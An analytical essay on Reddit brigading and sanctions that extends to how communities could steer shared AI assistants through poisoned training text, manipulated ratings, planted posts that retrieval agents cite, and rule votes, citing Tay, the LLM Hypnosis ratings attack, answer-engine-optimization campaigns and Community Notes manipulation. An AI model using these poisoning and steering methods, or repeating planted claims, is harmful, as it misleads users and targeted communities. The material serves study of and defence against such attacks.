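Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on what the platform is trying to prevent. Someone worried about radicalization might reasonably object to it. But an insult on thedonald.win does no direct damage to a targeted subreddit, and fewer active members probably means fewer potential raiders. The relevant risk to the subreddit is that members of the new site will organize raids on Reddit.

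If a banned community moves to another site and organizes raids from there, the Reddit administrator is in a worse position than before. She can't delete the linking post, warn the moderators of the community that posted it or see who read it. YouTube had the same difficulty with raids that began on 4chan, as did the platforms targeted by raids planned on Discord. Raiders still need Reddit accounts to comment or vote on Reddit, so she can suspend those accounts and watch for visitors arriving from the new site. But the suspensions only affect individuals, and the people running the new site have little reason to cooperate with a company that expelled them.

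The number of raids also matters. Suppose a subreddit sends 50 people on each of 10 raids a month, and a ban cuts the number of willing raiders to 20. If those 20 keep to the same schedule, the targets receive 200 hostile visits a month instead of 500. If they start raiding every day because they are free from Reddit's moderators, the total rises to 600. The studies of migration don't rule out either a fall or a rise.

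### Measuring whether the attacks stopped

These studies measure how much people post, how many newcomers a community attracts and how hateful its language is, but none counts raids before and after a sanction. Their measures suit a policy on hate but are poor substitutes for a count of raids. A brigade can do its damage through votes or false reports without anyone using a word on a list of racist terms. A community can also grow more hateful in its own threads without raiding others.

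Trujillo and Cresci come closest, because they looked at comments in other subreddits. But most of those comments had nothing to do with raids, and twenty organized attacks could go unnoticed in an average of several thousand comments a day.

Raids are hard to study partly because most communities start few detectable ones. In Kumar and colleagues' data, even the most aggressive communities averaged about one hostile mobilization every two months, or three in six months. If attacks happen at random, a community with that average would start one or none in about 20% of six-month periods, even without a quarantine. A drop from three attacks in the six months before a quarantine to one in the six months after could therefore be due to chance. Researchers would need to combine dozens of quarantines to see a clear effect.

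With a subreddit like r/NoNewNormal, the numbers would be large enough to compare brigading before and after the ban. Reddit had identified around 80 brigades, so it presumably knew which accounts took part. It could have counted how often groups of those accounts appeared together in the targeted subreddits in the month before the ban and the month after. Reddit would have to allow for the effect of COVID news, and the count would miss people who opened new accounts. The comparison would still be better evidence of whether the ban worked than any measure of toxic language.

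### Warning first or banning early

The case for graduated sanctions conflicts with one lesson of the migration study. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues argue that if a platform is going to ban a community eventually, it should do so early, because a smaller community will take fewer people with it. Gradual steps also give the community time to prepare. After the quarantine of June 2019, r/The_Donald's moderators created thedonald.win as a backup and promoted it at the top of the subreddit. In November a moderator asked members to bookmark the site, so they had somewhere to go when Reddit restricted the subreddit three months later.

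This argument is fairly strong for communities whose whole purpose breaks the rules, because they would not give up that purpose after a warning. It is much weaker for brigading. The cycling subreddit can stop raiding and still discuss bicycles, and most communities that fight with their neighbours can do the same. Banning it after one raid would scatter thousands of people who took no part in it, when a message might have been enough to prevent further raids. Administrators also can't know in advance which communities they will eventually have to ban.

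A reasonable compromise is to keep the early steps but make them quick. The administrator could remove the link and write to the cyclists' moderators on the first evening. If another raid followed, she could suspend the people who called for it and give the moderators a week to show that they were removing posts that called for raids. Moderators who did nothing would lose their positions. She would ban the community only if its members kept raiding under new moderators. The sanctions would still be graduated, but the process would take weeks rather than the year that passed between r/The_Donald's quarantine and its ban.

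She would also benefit from a sanction aimed more directly at raids. For example, Reddit could block links from the cycling subreddit to the drivers' subreddit for a month, and ignore votes in the drivers' threads from accounts that had just opened a hostile post about them. Cyclists could get around the link block by posting screenshots, but this wouldn't get around the vote filter. They could still talk to one another and use the rest of Reddit, so the sanction would do very little harm to bystanders.

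### How often Reddit enforces the rule

How well the threat of a sanction deters a community depends on how often Reddit carries it out. The ban on r/NoNewNormal and the proceedings over interference with Jewish subreddits show that Reddit will act, but not how often.

The total number of investigations wouldn't be enough to judge how vigorously Reddit enforces its rule against interference. Acting on 500 complaints in six months would be vigorous enforcement if Reddit had received 600, but feeble if it had received 20,000. The count would also have to separate interference from other violations of the Moderator Code of Conduct, and messages from removals and bans.

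Even a good count of complaints would miss communities that don't know how to complain or have given up. ADL reports that after moderators of Jewish subreddits complained, Reddit gave its safety staff refresher training and changed its procedures so that concerns from identity-based communities would reliably reach the right people. If these changes work, recorded complaints could rise for a while even if there are fewer raids.

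## How one community can affect others through a shared AI system

When the cyclists raided the drivers' thread about overtaking, the drivers could see it happening. The comments had usernames and timestamps, and they were all in one thread, which a moderator could lock. Now suppose that both subreddits use the same AI assistant, and that people who belong to neither ask it whether a car should overtake a bicycle on a bend. If the cyclists can change the assistant's answer, they will affect all these people without commenting in the drivers' subreddit.

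A shared AI system is one model or assistant that several communities use and can influence through data, ratings or rules. One community's conduct can reach the others by four routes:

- Training text. Companies train models on text from the web, so what a community writes today may shape the next model.
- Ratings. Users mark answers as good or bad, and the company adjusts the model to give more of the answers they liked.
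- Retrieved sources. Many assistants look up web pages while answering a question, so a new post can affect an answer without any change to the model.
- Votes on rules. A company could let users vote on the rules that its assistant follows.

The table compares these with an ordinary raid. The timings are rough, because companies update their systems on different schedules.

| Route | Whom it reaches | How soon | Whether the target could notice |
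|---|---|---|---|
| Raided thread | People reading the thread | Within hours | Yes, apart from votes and reports |
| Training text | Anyone who asks the next model about the subject | Often months | Only by asking the model, and then without learning which text was responsible |
| Ratings | Anyone who uses the updated model | At the next update | Hardly, because the company holds the ratings |
| Retrieved sources | People whose questions lead the assistant to the page | As soon as the assistant can find the page | Sometimes, because the assistant may cite the page |
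| Votes on rules | Everyone who uses the assistant | When the rule takes effect | Yes, if the company publishes the rule |

In Oates's terms, harm through a shared model is closer to greenhouse gases than harm from a raid is, because everybody's contributions go into the same model and everybody gets the result. The fit isn't perfect, since a falsehood about drivers hurts drivers more than it hurts gardeners. The jurisdiction problem also gets worse, because the drivers' moderators have no tools inside the assistant.

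### Tay

The best-known attack on a public chatbot happened in 2016, when Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. In a post that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Microsoft says it had built filters, tested Tay with varied groups of users, and expected Tay to improve through more interaction. But Tay quickly began to post racist messages and deny the Holocaust, BBC's *Tay* reports. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". The company suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

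What the attackers changed is less clear. PCWorld reports that Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, did not explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that Tay would repeat a phrase on request and also add it to its vocabulary. If Tay did learn the phrases, the attackers changed what strangers heard, but if it only repeated them, a stranger who asked it about music would have got the same reply as before.

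Microsoft's chatbot Tay sent several people almost identical messages condemning GamerGate, and some observers suspected that the company had started editing the bot's tweets. Outsiders couldn't easily tell what Tay had learned from users and what Microsoft had written.

The attackers' identity is uncertain too. Statt's *Microsoft apologizes for 'offensive and hurtful tweets' from its AI bot* mentions a general belief that a board on 4chan was involved. If so, the attack on Tay is the closest example of a brigade against a shared system, although nothing in Microsoft's account suggests that the attackers were targeting another community. People noticed the problem quickly because Tay posted in public. A similar problem could go unnoticed for much longer in an assistant that answers each person privately.

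### How small a group can steer a model

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how large a group has to be to change a model through its training data. They had gig workers in mind, who may have good reasons to change how a platform's algorithm treats them. They describe their approach as "decidedly not adversarial", but the same mathematics applies to groups with worse motives.

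In their model, a company trains a classifier, a program that assigns a label to each item, such as a skill to a résumé. A group makes up a fraction α of the people supplying the data. Its members add a distinctive feature, called the signal, to their items and give those items a label they have agreed on. The group succeeds if the classifier later assigns that label to other items with the signal. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, restate the guaranteed success rate as

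S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α) / α] × P₀(X*) × [(1 − ε)Δ + ε] / (1 − 2ε).

The terms are as follows:

- (1 − α) / α is the number of ordinary items for each item from the group. If the group supplies 0.5% of the data, this is 199.
- P₀(X*) is how often the signal occurs in the ordinary data. A rare signal has less competition.
- Δ is the largest lead that any rival label has over the group's label on items with the signal, again in the ordinary data. It is 0 if the group's label is already the most likely one and 1 if a rival label is certain.
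- ε measures how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one. It is 0 for a perfect classifier and must be below one half.

The reasoning is easiest to follow with a perfect classifier. Take an item x that has the signal, and let P₁(x) and P₀(x) be how often it occurs in the group's data and in the ordinary data. The group is sure to win at x if its own examples outweigh the rival label's lead among everybody else:

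αP₁(x) > (1 − α)ΔP₀(x).

Wherever the group loses, P₁(x) is therefore at most [(1 − α) / α]ΔP₀(x). Summing this limit over every item with the signal gives the largest share of cases the group can lose, and subtracting that share from 1 gives the bound.

Suppose a group supplies 0.5% of the data and faces the worst case, Δ = 1. If one ordinary item in 10,000 has the signal, the guaranteed success rate is 1 − 199 × 0.0001, or about 98%. If one in 100 has it, the result is negative, so the bound guarantees nothing. To be sure of 90% success, the group would need about 0.1% of the data in the first case and 9% in the second. (Hardt and colleagues corrected how ε enters their analysis in 2024, and later papers write that part in different ways. The versions agree when ε is 0.)

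Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers. When the group could change both the text and the label, it controlled the model's output with fewer than 125 altered résumés, under 0.5% of the training data. When it could change only the text, it had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the label it wanted. This got the label onto the model's list of skills but not reliably into first place.

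Longer training made the groups more powerful. Assigning random labels to some of the other résumés also made them more powerful, because it weakened the competing patterns. A company therefore can't assume that a better-trained model will be harder to steer.

The bound suggests that small communities are more exposed than famous ones. Millions of people write about cars, so a few hundred cyclists would have trouble changing what a model associates with cars in general. But a subreddit of 900 drivers is hardly mentioned by outsiders, so a group that wanted to damage its reputation would have little other writing to outweigh.

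This is an extrapolation, because the theory covers classifiers with a fixed list of labels, but language models write free text. It also measures only whether the group got what it wanted, and a study of spillovers would have to measure the effect on everyone else's results too. In the résumé experiment, the signal was a formatting mark that hardly anyone used, so most freelancers would never have triggered it.

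### When several groups act at once

Hardt and colleagues considered one group acting alone, but a shared system will often have several. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, added a penalty for competition to the bound. For a perfect classifier, the penalty for group c is

ξ × (ᾱ − α_c − β_c) / α_c.

α_c is the group's own share of the data, ᾱ is the combined share of all the groups, and β_c is the share of the other groups that want the same label. The numerator is therefore the share of the groups that want a different label. ξ limits how much of one group's altered data can land on another group's signal.

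Suppose the cyclists control 1% of the data and the drivers 2%, they want opposite labels, and ξ is 10%. The penalty lowers the cyclists' guarantee by 10% × 2 / 1 = 20 percentage points and the drivers' by 10% × 1 / 2 = 5 points. If a pedestrians' group with another 1% joins the cyclists' side, the cyclists' penalty stays at 20 points but the drivers' doubles to 10, so an ally helps mainly by lowering the other side's guarantee.

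These bounds are guaranteed minimums that don't predict actual results, and a group may do better. Experiments do show such interactions, though. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), researchers simulated groups trying to change the rankings of particular items. Two groups that were both promoting items could help each other, while a promoting group and a demoting group interfered with each other. Adding a third group changed the results for the first two in ways that were hard to interpret. The researchers don't claim that this pattern will always hold.

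In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) went on to derive bounds that a group can calculate while knowing little about the others. They tested these bounds on classifiers trained with synthetic data and US census data. Both this paper and the earlier version assume that nobody belongs to two groups, which is untrue of subreddits. The earlier version also requires each group to be a random sample of the population before it acts. Cyclists who write about cars are unlikely to be a random sample, but the later paper shows how to allow for some difference.

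Poor coordination also weakens a group. Karan and colleagues repeated the résumé experiment but had some members get the instructions wrong, for instance by using the wrong character. In the worst cases, success fell from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group with 0.25% of the data did better when 10% of its members made mistakes than a group twice as large did when 40% made mistakes.

That is mildly reassuring about brigades, because their members choose when to post and write their own insults. But a marketing firm that controls fifty accounts can follow the same instructions with each one.

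People already try to influence deployed systems by changing what they publish or how they behave. Karan (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action With Two Collectives*, a blog post about the experiments with two groups, mentions Taylor Swift's fans organizing to promote new versions of her songs, artists adding watermarks to protect their work, and people publishing flattering articles about themselves for language models to pick up. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) points to a running list of such efforts, including campaigns by artists, gig workers and contract workers. Others may lose out, as when one song displaces another, but these people want to promote or protect themselves rather than harm a rival community.

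### Ratings that change the model for everyone

Ratings may be more powerful than text because a company collects them to change the model's behaviour. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked whether one ordinary user could exploit this. Their hypothetical attacker can only send prompts and rate the answers. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a false statement, then rates that answer highly.

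They tested this on two small open models with about 7 billion parameters each, and report results mainly for one of them. In the standard set-up, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker and the rest stood in for ordinary feedback. One test used an invented animal, which the model could not have learned about beforehand. The model chose the false description in 5% of multiple-choice questions before the attack and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. In tests with fake financial news, the rate of false answers rose from 34% to about 81%.

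Scores on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed. A company that checked only those scores would probably have missed the attack, and members of a community would have had to ask the model about their community to find out.

Forty cyclists could produce 200 ratings by giving five each. Even when 100 false ratings were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the fake news in 73% of cases. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary ratings don't cancel out the false ones because they mostly concern other subjects, while the false ones all pull in one direction. If that is right, more feedback about cooking and homework would do little to protect the drivers. They would need people to rate answers about driving, and nobody would know to do that unless somebody had noticed the attack.

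The results are much weaker for open-ended questions, which are closer to how people use an assistant. With up to 5,000 examples, as many as 40% of them from the attacker, the model went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the financial news. With 10,000 examples, half of them from the attacker, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. The exception was insecure computer code, which the model produced in 60% of open-ended answers under the standard set-up. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favour something it could already do than to make it accept a new fact.

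The training method also mattered. When the researchers switched from their main method to another common one, the false answer appeared in only about 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of open-ended ones. They call these effects comparable to those of the main method, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier rates of 51% and 65%.

Hillel and colleagues tested the attack in simulation, not on a commercial assistant, and they acknowledge that companies may have safeguards they could not test. A company might discard most ratings or limit the influence of any one account, and either could defeat the attack. The study is good evidence that a small model can learn false claims from ratings, but not that forty cyclists could teach false claims to a deployed assistant.

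User feedback has caused problems in a deployed AI system without an attack. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 account of sycophancy, or excessive agreeableness, in its GPT-4o model as an example of the risk of learning from users' ratings. This supports the idea that ratings can change a model for everyone, but it provides little evidence about whether a hostile minority could choose how the model changes.

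### Posts that assistants look up

The best evidence from deployed systems is for retrieval. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental health treatments, stopped members from starting new threads about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Peptides are a broad class of compounds, including approved weight-loss drugs and poorly regulated products. PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You* reports that the subreddit has roughly 830,000 members.

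According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators said that companies were using the subreddit for "answer engine optimization" (AEO), the business of getting a brand into the answers that AI systems give. Jacobs reports in *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts* that, by the moderators' account, the posts look like ordinary health questions, the discussion attracts real users, and mentions of a brand seem to come up naturally. Some accounts have convincing histories, and some belong to real people who receive payment or other rewards.

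The moderators had good reason to suspect a commercial campaign. PPC Land, a marketing news site, quotes a firm called RedRover advertising "an army of agents" that publishes blog content and Reddit posts for this purpose. But the moderators were inferring who wrote particular posts. In one case, they deleted a thread in which a supposed patient asked about cholesterol and later added a link to an app for tracking peptide doses, because they believed the app's makers had posted it.

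Their account is also evidence that people tried to change AI answers, but not that they succeeded, because it doesn't compare what ChatGPT or Google told people about a product before and after the attempts. The best evidence on whether such attempts work comes from an experiment by Hal Triedman, Tingwei Zhang and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell University, which 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes.

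Researchers studied AI agents that search the web and write answers with citations. In roughly half of all queries, the agents cited sites where users write the content, such as Reddit and Wikipedia. The researchers inserted promotional text into real pages before the agents received them, without posting anything on Reddit. As few as 13 words were often enough to change the agents' answers. After the researchers added a sentence praising a Mexican restaurant to a comment from r/austinfood, a model recommended the restaurant and linked to the thread. A single altered comment could affect the answers to a group of related questions.

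This shows what happens once an agent retrieves the altered text. On the live site, a comment would first have to get past moderators and other users, and the agent would have to find it among competing pages. The examples were also advertisements, and an agent might be more cautious about an accusation against a community than about a restaurant tip.

Zhang pointed out that moderators can't reasonably ban restaurant recommendations just because an AI system might read them. If they remove false ones, much of the benefit goes to people who will never visit r/austinfood. As with Oates's towns and their parks, volunteer moderators who think only of their own members will do less of this work than everyone else would like.

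Strict moderation also restricts members acting in good faith. The r/biohackers moderators still allowed discussion of peptides and hormone therapy in weekly threads, but members with honest questions could no longer start their own threads. One moderator worried about punishing people who had done nothing malicious. Reddit told 404 Media that it has sophisticated systems for detecting inauthentic behaviour, and that attempts to gain visibility in chatbots can backfire when users recognize them.

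The companies are selling products rather than mobilizing one community against another, so this is not brigading. But their actions show that people with something to gain will try to influence an assistant through someone else's subreddit. The harm also extends beyond the subreddit, because someone who asks a chatbot about peptides may never learn that the recommendation began as a planted comment.

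### Answers that moderators could not switch off

Text from one community can cause trouble in another even without an attack. Reddit's AI tool, Reddit Answers, answers questions using posts from across the site. In October 2025, a healthcare worker who had posted in r/FamilyMedicine found, below the post, a link to an AI-generated answer about chronic pain. Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* reports that the first post cited in that answer urged people to stop their prescribed medicines and take a high dose of kratom, a plant extract that is illegal in some American states. 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin* reports that the tool also suggested heroin for pain.

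The moderators of r/FamilyMedicine could not remove the AI-generated answer, though they could have deleted that advice if a user had written it in a comment. Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin* reports that several moderators, particularly from health subreddits, complained that they could not turn the feature off or flag a dangerous answer. Reddit then stopped showing related answers on sensitive topics beneath posts, but it did not say which topics. It also didn't appear to plan to give moderators any control over the feature.

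The person who praised kratom was probably not thinking about r/FamilyMedicine. The post may have been a joke, or normal for the community where it appeared. Reddit's tool showed it where readers expect medical advice, and the people who normally check such advice could not intervene.

Reddit told 404 Media that the tool excludes content from private and quarantined communities. A quarantine therefore also limits what a community can contribute to answers elsewhere, which it did not do when Reddit quarantined r/The_Donald. That could matter more to outsiders than a drop in newcomers to the community.

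### Votes on an assistant's rules

One community could affect another by changing the shared assistant's rules, though this is so far hypothetical. Suppose a company lets users vote on a proposal that its assistant should treat advice from motoring forums as unreliable. If 300 people vote, with 120 for and 180 against, then 61 recruits from the cycling subreddit could pass the proposal by 181 to 180. If 30,000 people vote in the same proportions, the cyclists would need 6,001 recruits, so the danger is greatest when few people take part.

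Wikipedia has already had to deal with people recruited to join its discussions, but it can give newcomers' opinions less weight, whereas a simple ballot counts every vote equally. An article's title also mainly affects that article's readers, while a rule for a shared assistant affects everyone who asks it a relevant question, including people who didn't know there was a vote.

The drivers could at least read the new rule if the company published it. A vaguer rule would be harder to challenge. "Prefer sources that put safety first" sounds harmless, and the drivers might not realize that the assistant had stopped using their subreddit until somebody tested it.

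### Whether one community has done this to another

There seems to be no documented case of one community deliberately turning a shared model against another. Tay comes closest if 4chan users were responsible, but they had no target community. At r/biohackers the suspected attackers were companies looking for customers, and nobody attacked Reddit Answers. The experiments with training data and ratings show possible methods, but not that a hostile community has used them on a deployed system.

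One reason may be that it isn't much fun. Hardt and colleagues adapt a standard argument about why people join collective efforts. Suppose taking part costs a person c, and people who stay out still get a fraction γ of the benefit. A self-interested person will then join only if

S(α) > c / (1 − γ).

With a cost of 0.2 and half the benefit going even to people who don't join, nobody would want to join until the group was already succeeding 40% of the time. Ordinary raids avoid this problem because raiders enjoy the raid itself. A raider can post an insult and boast about it a minute later, while someone who rates an assistant's answers has to wait for the next update and may never find out whether the ratings had any effect.

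That could change if a few committed people did the work, perhaps with automated accounts, or if a group found a way to see results quickly. Retrieval already gives fairly quick results, which may be why the commercial campaigns use it.

Attacks may also have happened without anyone noticing. A community that got worse answers about itself might blame the model's ordinary errors, and only the company could check whether a group of accounts had rated answers about it the same way. The lack of a known case is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried. An attack through retrieval would be easier to catch if the assistant linked to its sources, because the target could see which post it had used.

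## Protecting communities that share an AI system

The company that runs a shared assistant is its central layer of moderation and faces many of the same questions as Reddit's administrators. Suppose the cyclists and the drivers both rate one assistant's answers. The company has to decide whose ratings affect which answers, how to combine the ratings, and what to do when five hundred arrive in one evening.

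Community Notes, a large working system on the social network X (formerly Twitter), offers some guidance. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. The system publishes a note only if it finds support among people who usually disagree. It deals with notes rather than an assistant's answers, but its volunteers, like the users of a shared assistant, are divided and have reasons to cheat. Most of the operator's other choices rest on argument and on comparisons with ordinary platforms.

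| Choice | What platforms already do | New cost | Evidence for using it on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate or pool ratings | Let each community write its own rules | Small communities have few ratings to learn from | Argument only |
| Record where ratings come from | Keep records of votes and traffic | Ratings can expose private questions | In limited use on Community Notes |
| Decide who may rate what | Set minimum account ages and filter strangers | Newcomers and affected outsiders lose their say | Entry conditions in use; standing by topic is argument only |
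| Combine ratings | Count votes, or look for agreement across a divide | Each side can block the other | Surveys, simulations and live use |
| Investigate surges | Hold suspicious content for review | Honest reactions to news have to wait | Argument only |
| Hear appeals | Let banned users ask for reconsideration | Private evidence and repeated appeals | Argument only |

### Separate assistants or a shared one

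The simplest protection is to give each community its own settings and adjust its version of the assistant using only its own members' ratings. If cyclists gave harsh ratings to answers in a drivers' community, for example, those ratings would not change the drivers' version.

Counting only a community's own ratings would make the results less accurate for small communities. If 50 people rate an answer and half of them approve, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, compared with about 1.4 points for 5,000 ratings. The operator could reduce this error by treating the pooled result as, for example, 100 extra ratings from the community. A community's own ratings would then carry 90% of the weight if it had 900 of them but only 20% if it had 25, so small communities would get the least protection from outsiders even though they need it most.

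Giving each community its own version of the assistant also doesn't help people who belong to neither. A tourist who asks about overtaking needs a default answer, and the two communities can fight over what it should be. Hostile text can still reach every version through training data and web searches. An assistant that learns only from r/conspiracy's ratings would presumably tell its members what they want to hear.

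It seems sensible to keep separate ratings for each community on matters of taste, such as tone and length, and to pool ratings of accuracy. Many disputes would not fit clearly into either category, though. For example, drivers may see "too cautious" as a complaint about taste, while cyclists think their lives depend on that caution.

### Recording where ratings come from

The operator has to know which community each rating came from to separate the ratings or investigate them later. It could store which communities a rater belongs to and whether the rater had just followed a link from one of them. Platforms can already collect this kind of information about votes.

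The privacy risk is higher with an assistant because people ask it things they would never post in public. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) used public Community Notes records to estimate the political leaning of individual raters from the notes they had marked as helpful. Ratings of an assistant's answers about debt or depression could reveal far more.

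Community Notes also has a more discreet way to show where a note's support comes from. Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI programs that propose notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains that programs with a good enough record can see how many ratings each of their notes has received from each of three groups: one side of the system's scale of viewpoints, the middle, and the other side. The programs can't see who gave the ratings. An assistant's operator could publish similar totals for each community, as long as it withheld any total small enough to identify someone.

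### Who may rate what

To rate notes on Community Notes, a person needs an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and no recent violations of X's policies, according to Nudo and colleagues. New members start by rating notes and can write them only after building up a record. Like the minimum account ages that some subreddits set, these conditions would let in a hostile cyclist with an old account and keep out an honest person who joined last month.

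Granting standing by topic would be more precise. The operator could let only drivers rate answers about driving, or give their ratings more weight. But whoever decides which answers are about driving has a good deal of power over the result. The operator also has to decide who counts as a driver. If joining the drivers' subreddit is enough, five hundred cyclists can join it in a minute. If raters need six months of participation there, someone who just passed the driving test has no say in advice for new drivers.

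People can also have a stake in an answer without belonging to any of the communities that rate it. A pedestrian who has never used Reddit has an interest in what the assistant tells drivers about crossings. Membership rules would not include that person, so the operator might have to consult road-safety groups or survey the public.

### Three ways to count the same ratings

Suppose a user asks the assistant how to join a motorway from a short slip road. Two hundred drivers rate the answer, and 90% approve. Then someone links to it in the cycling subreddit, and 500 cyclists rate it, of whom 10% approve. The answer now has 180 approvals from drivers and 50 from cyclists.

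| Method | Calculation | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all the ratings | (180 + 50) / 700 | 33% |
| Give each community equal weight | (90% + 10%) / 2 | 50% |
| Count only the drivers | 180 / 200 | 90% |

If the operator keeps answers that more than half of raters approve, the drivers' answer fails under the first method, falls just short under the second, and passes under the third.

Each of these methods involves a judgment about who has a claim on the answer. Pooling the ratings gives everyone who turns up an equal claim. Equal weighting gives the two communities equal claims, whatever their size, and counting only the drivers' ratings gives drivers the only claim. Counting only the drivers seems right for this question, because most countries ban bicycles from motorways, and the many cyclists who also drive can rate the answer as drivers. It would be indefensible for a question about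 overtaking a bicycle, since the cyclist is the one who gets hurt. The ratings could be identical in both cases, so the operator can't choose the right method from the ratings alone.

Equal weighting also invites people to split their communities. If the cyclists divide into *m* communities that each approve at 10%, the average becomes

(90 + 10*m*) / (*m* + 1).

Approval is 30% with three cycling communities, already below the pooled figure, and 18% with nine. The cyclists would only need to set up new subreddits for road bikes, mountain bikes and so on, and the drivers could retaliate by dividing theirs. A minimum size or age for communities would slow this down, but it would also silence small communities that exist for good reasons.

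Giving large communities only a little more weight than small ones still lets people gain influence by splitting. Let *w*(*n*) be the weight of a community with *n* raters. Splitting a community leaves its total weight unchanged only if *w*(*a* + *b*) = *w*(*a*) + *w*(*b*) for communities of any size. A community of *n* people then has *n* times the weight of one person, which is the same as pooling all the raters. An operator therefore needs information besides size to improve on a headcount without rewarding splitting.

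### Rewarding agreement across a divide

Community Notes uses people's past ratings. It doesn't ask which community they belong to, so founding nine subreddits would gain the cyclists nothing. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the original algorithm, which predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n*:

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

A rating is 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "not helpful", and a later option, "somewhat helpful", counts as 0.5. The terms are as follows:

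- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is how generous this rater is.
- fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint, a position on a single scale that the algorithm works out from the pattern of ratings.
- fₙ is the note's position on the same scale. If fᵤ and fₙ have the same sign, the prediction goes up, and if they have opposite signs, it goes down.
- iₙ is the helpfulness left over once the other terms have explained what they can. It is the note's score.

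The algorithm chooses the values that minimize the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each i and of μ, but only 0.03 times the square of each f, so explaining a rating by viewpoint adds less penalty than explaining it by helpfulness. In the original version, a note with a score of at least 0.40 became public, one with a score of −0.08 or less counted as unhelpful, and any note in between needed more ratings. The published rule now also requires fₙ to be between −0.5 and 0.5, so that strongly one-sided notes can't qualify.

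For example, suppose raters have viewpoints of either +1 or −1 and average generosity (iᵤ = 0), and μ is 0.17, a value estimated from X's data. If only raters on the +1 side rate a note and they all call it helpful, iₙ and fₙ have to add up to about 0.83. The smallest penalty comes from making fₙ five times as large as iₙ, which gives the note a score of only about 0.14, so it stays hidden even though every rater called it helpful.

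Now suppose nine people on the +1 side call a note helpful and one person on the −1 side does not. The note has 90% approval, but μ + iₙ + fₙ has to be about 1 and μ + iₙ − fₙ about 0, so iₙ is roughly 0.33 and the note fails again. The penalty, which this calculation ignores, would lower the score a little further. A note that both sides call helpful scores well above 0.40.

After a first round, the algorithm also drops raters who matched its provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, then runs again. This removes careless raters and some hostile ones.

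Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the method in surveys of Twitter users. People who saw the notes it selected were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading posts than people who saw the posts alone. In an earlier survey, Republicans found its selections about ten percentage points more helpful than those of simpler methods, and Democrats found them about three points more helpful.

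If drivers and cyclists sit at opposite ends of the scale, the motorway answer scores about 0.5 − 0.17 = 0.33 and fails. Bringing 5,000 cyclists instead of 500 would hardly change the score, and the cyclists couldn't impose an answer that the drivers hated either. But the cyclists can still veto advice on motorways, because the method protects each side from being outnumbered without checking whether both sides should be rating the answer.

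A veto suits notes better than assistants. If a note is vetoed, the post appears without it, but a driver who asks an assistant a question still needs an answer. The operator could keep the previous answer, which favours whoever shaped it, or have the assistant set out the disagreement. Setting out the disagreement seems better for a question about overtaking, but odd for a request to explain a slip road.

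### Organized raters

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the real algorithm on simulated ratings, so they knew which notes were helpful. When every rater rated every note, the algorithm suppressed only 1.3% of the helpful ones. With ratings as sparse as they are on X, it suppressed about 30% to 40%, even when no raters tried to manipulate the outcome.

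They then added raters who marked down helpful notes from one side only. When these made up about 20% of all raters, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes they targeted, but other notes were unaffected. In polarized populations, as few as 5% of raters could suppress nine in ten targeted notes. Raters who attacked helpful notes from both sides could break the system with only about 12% of all raters, because they shifted the consensus and the filter stopped removing these raters.

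A raid on a single note probably needs far fewer than 58,000 accounts, which is about 5% of the roughly 1.15 million raters in X's data. The simulated attackers spread their ratings across many notes, whereas a brigade can concentrate on one. According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), the median human-written note has 23 raters, so 20% of them would be about five people. Five people with little rating history might not have the same effect as the simulated attackers.

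CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) reports that a channel on the messaging service Telegram asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of its X posts as unhelpful. The note had become public about three hours after someone proposed it and lost that status about a day later. Reporters found at least twenty similar calls by this channel and another. This closely resembles brigading, with Telegram as the source and X's note-rating system as the target.

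It is less clear that the call worked, because notes often disappear anyway. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 43,782 notes that became public between November 2022 and mid-2024, and found that 30.2% later lost that status. Notes received many new ratings after they became public. Raters who usually agreed with the note's author became more supportive and those who usually disagreed became more hostile, and the hostile ratings seem to have caused many of the disappearances. Some of these raters may have organized, but people who dislike a note under a favourite account can also rate it down without a Telegram channel prompting them.

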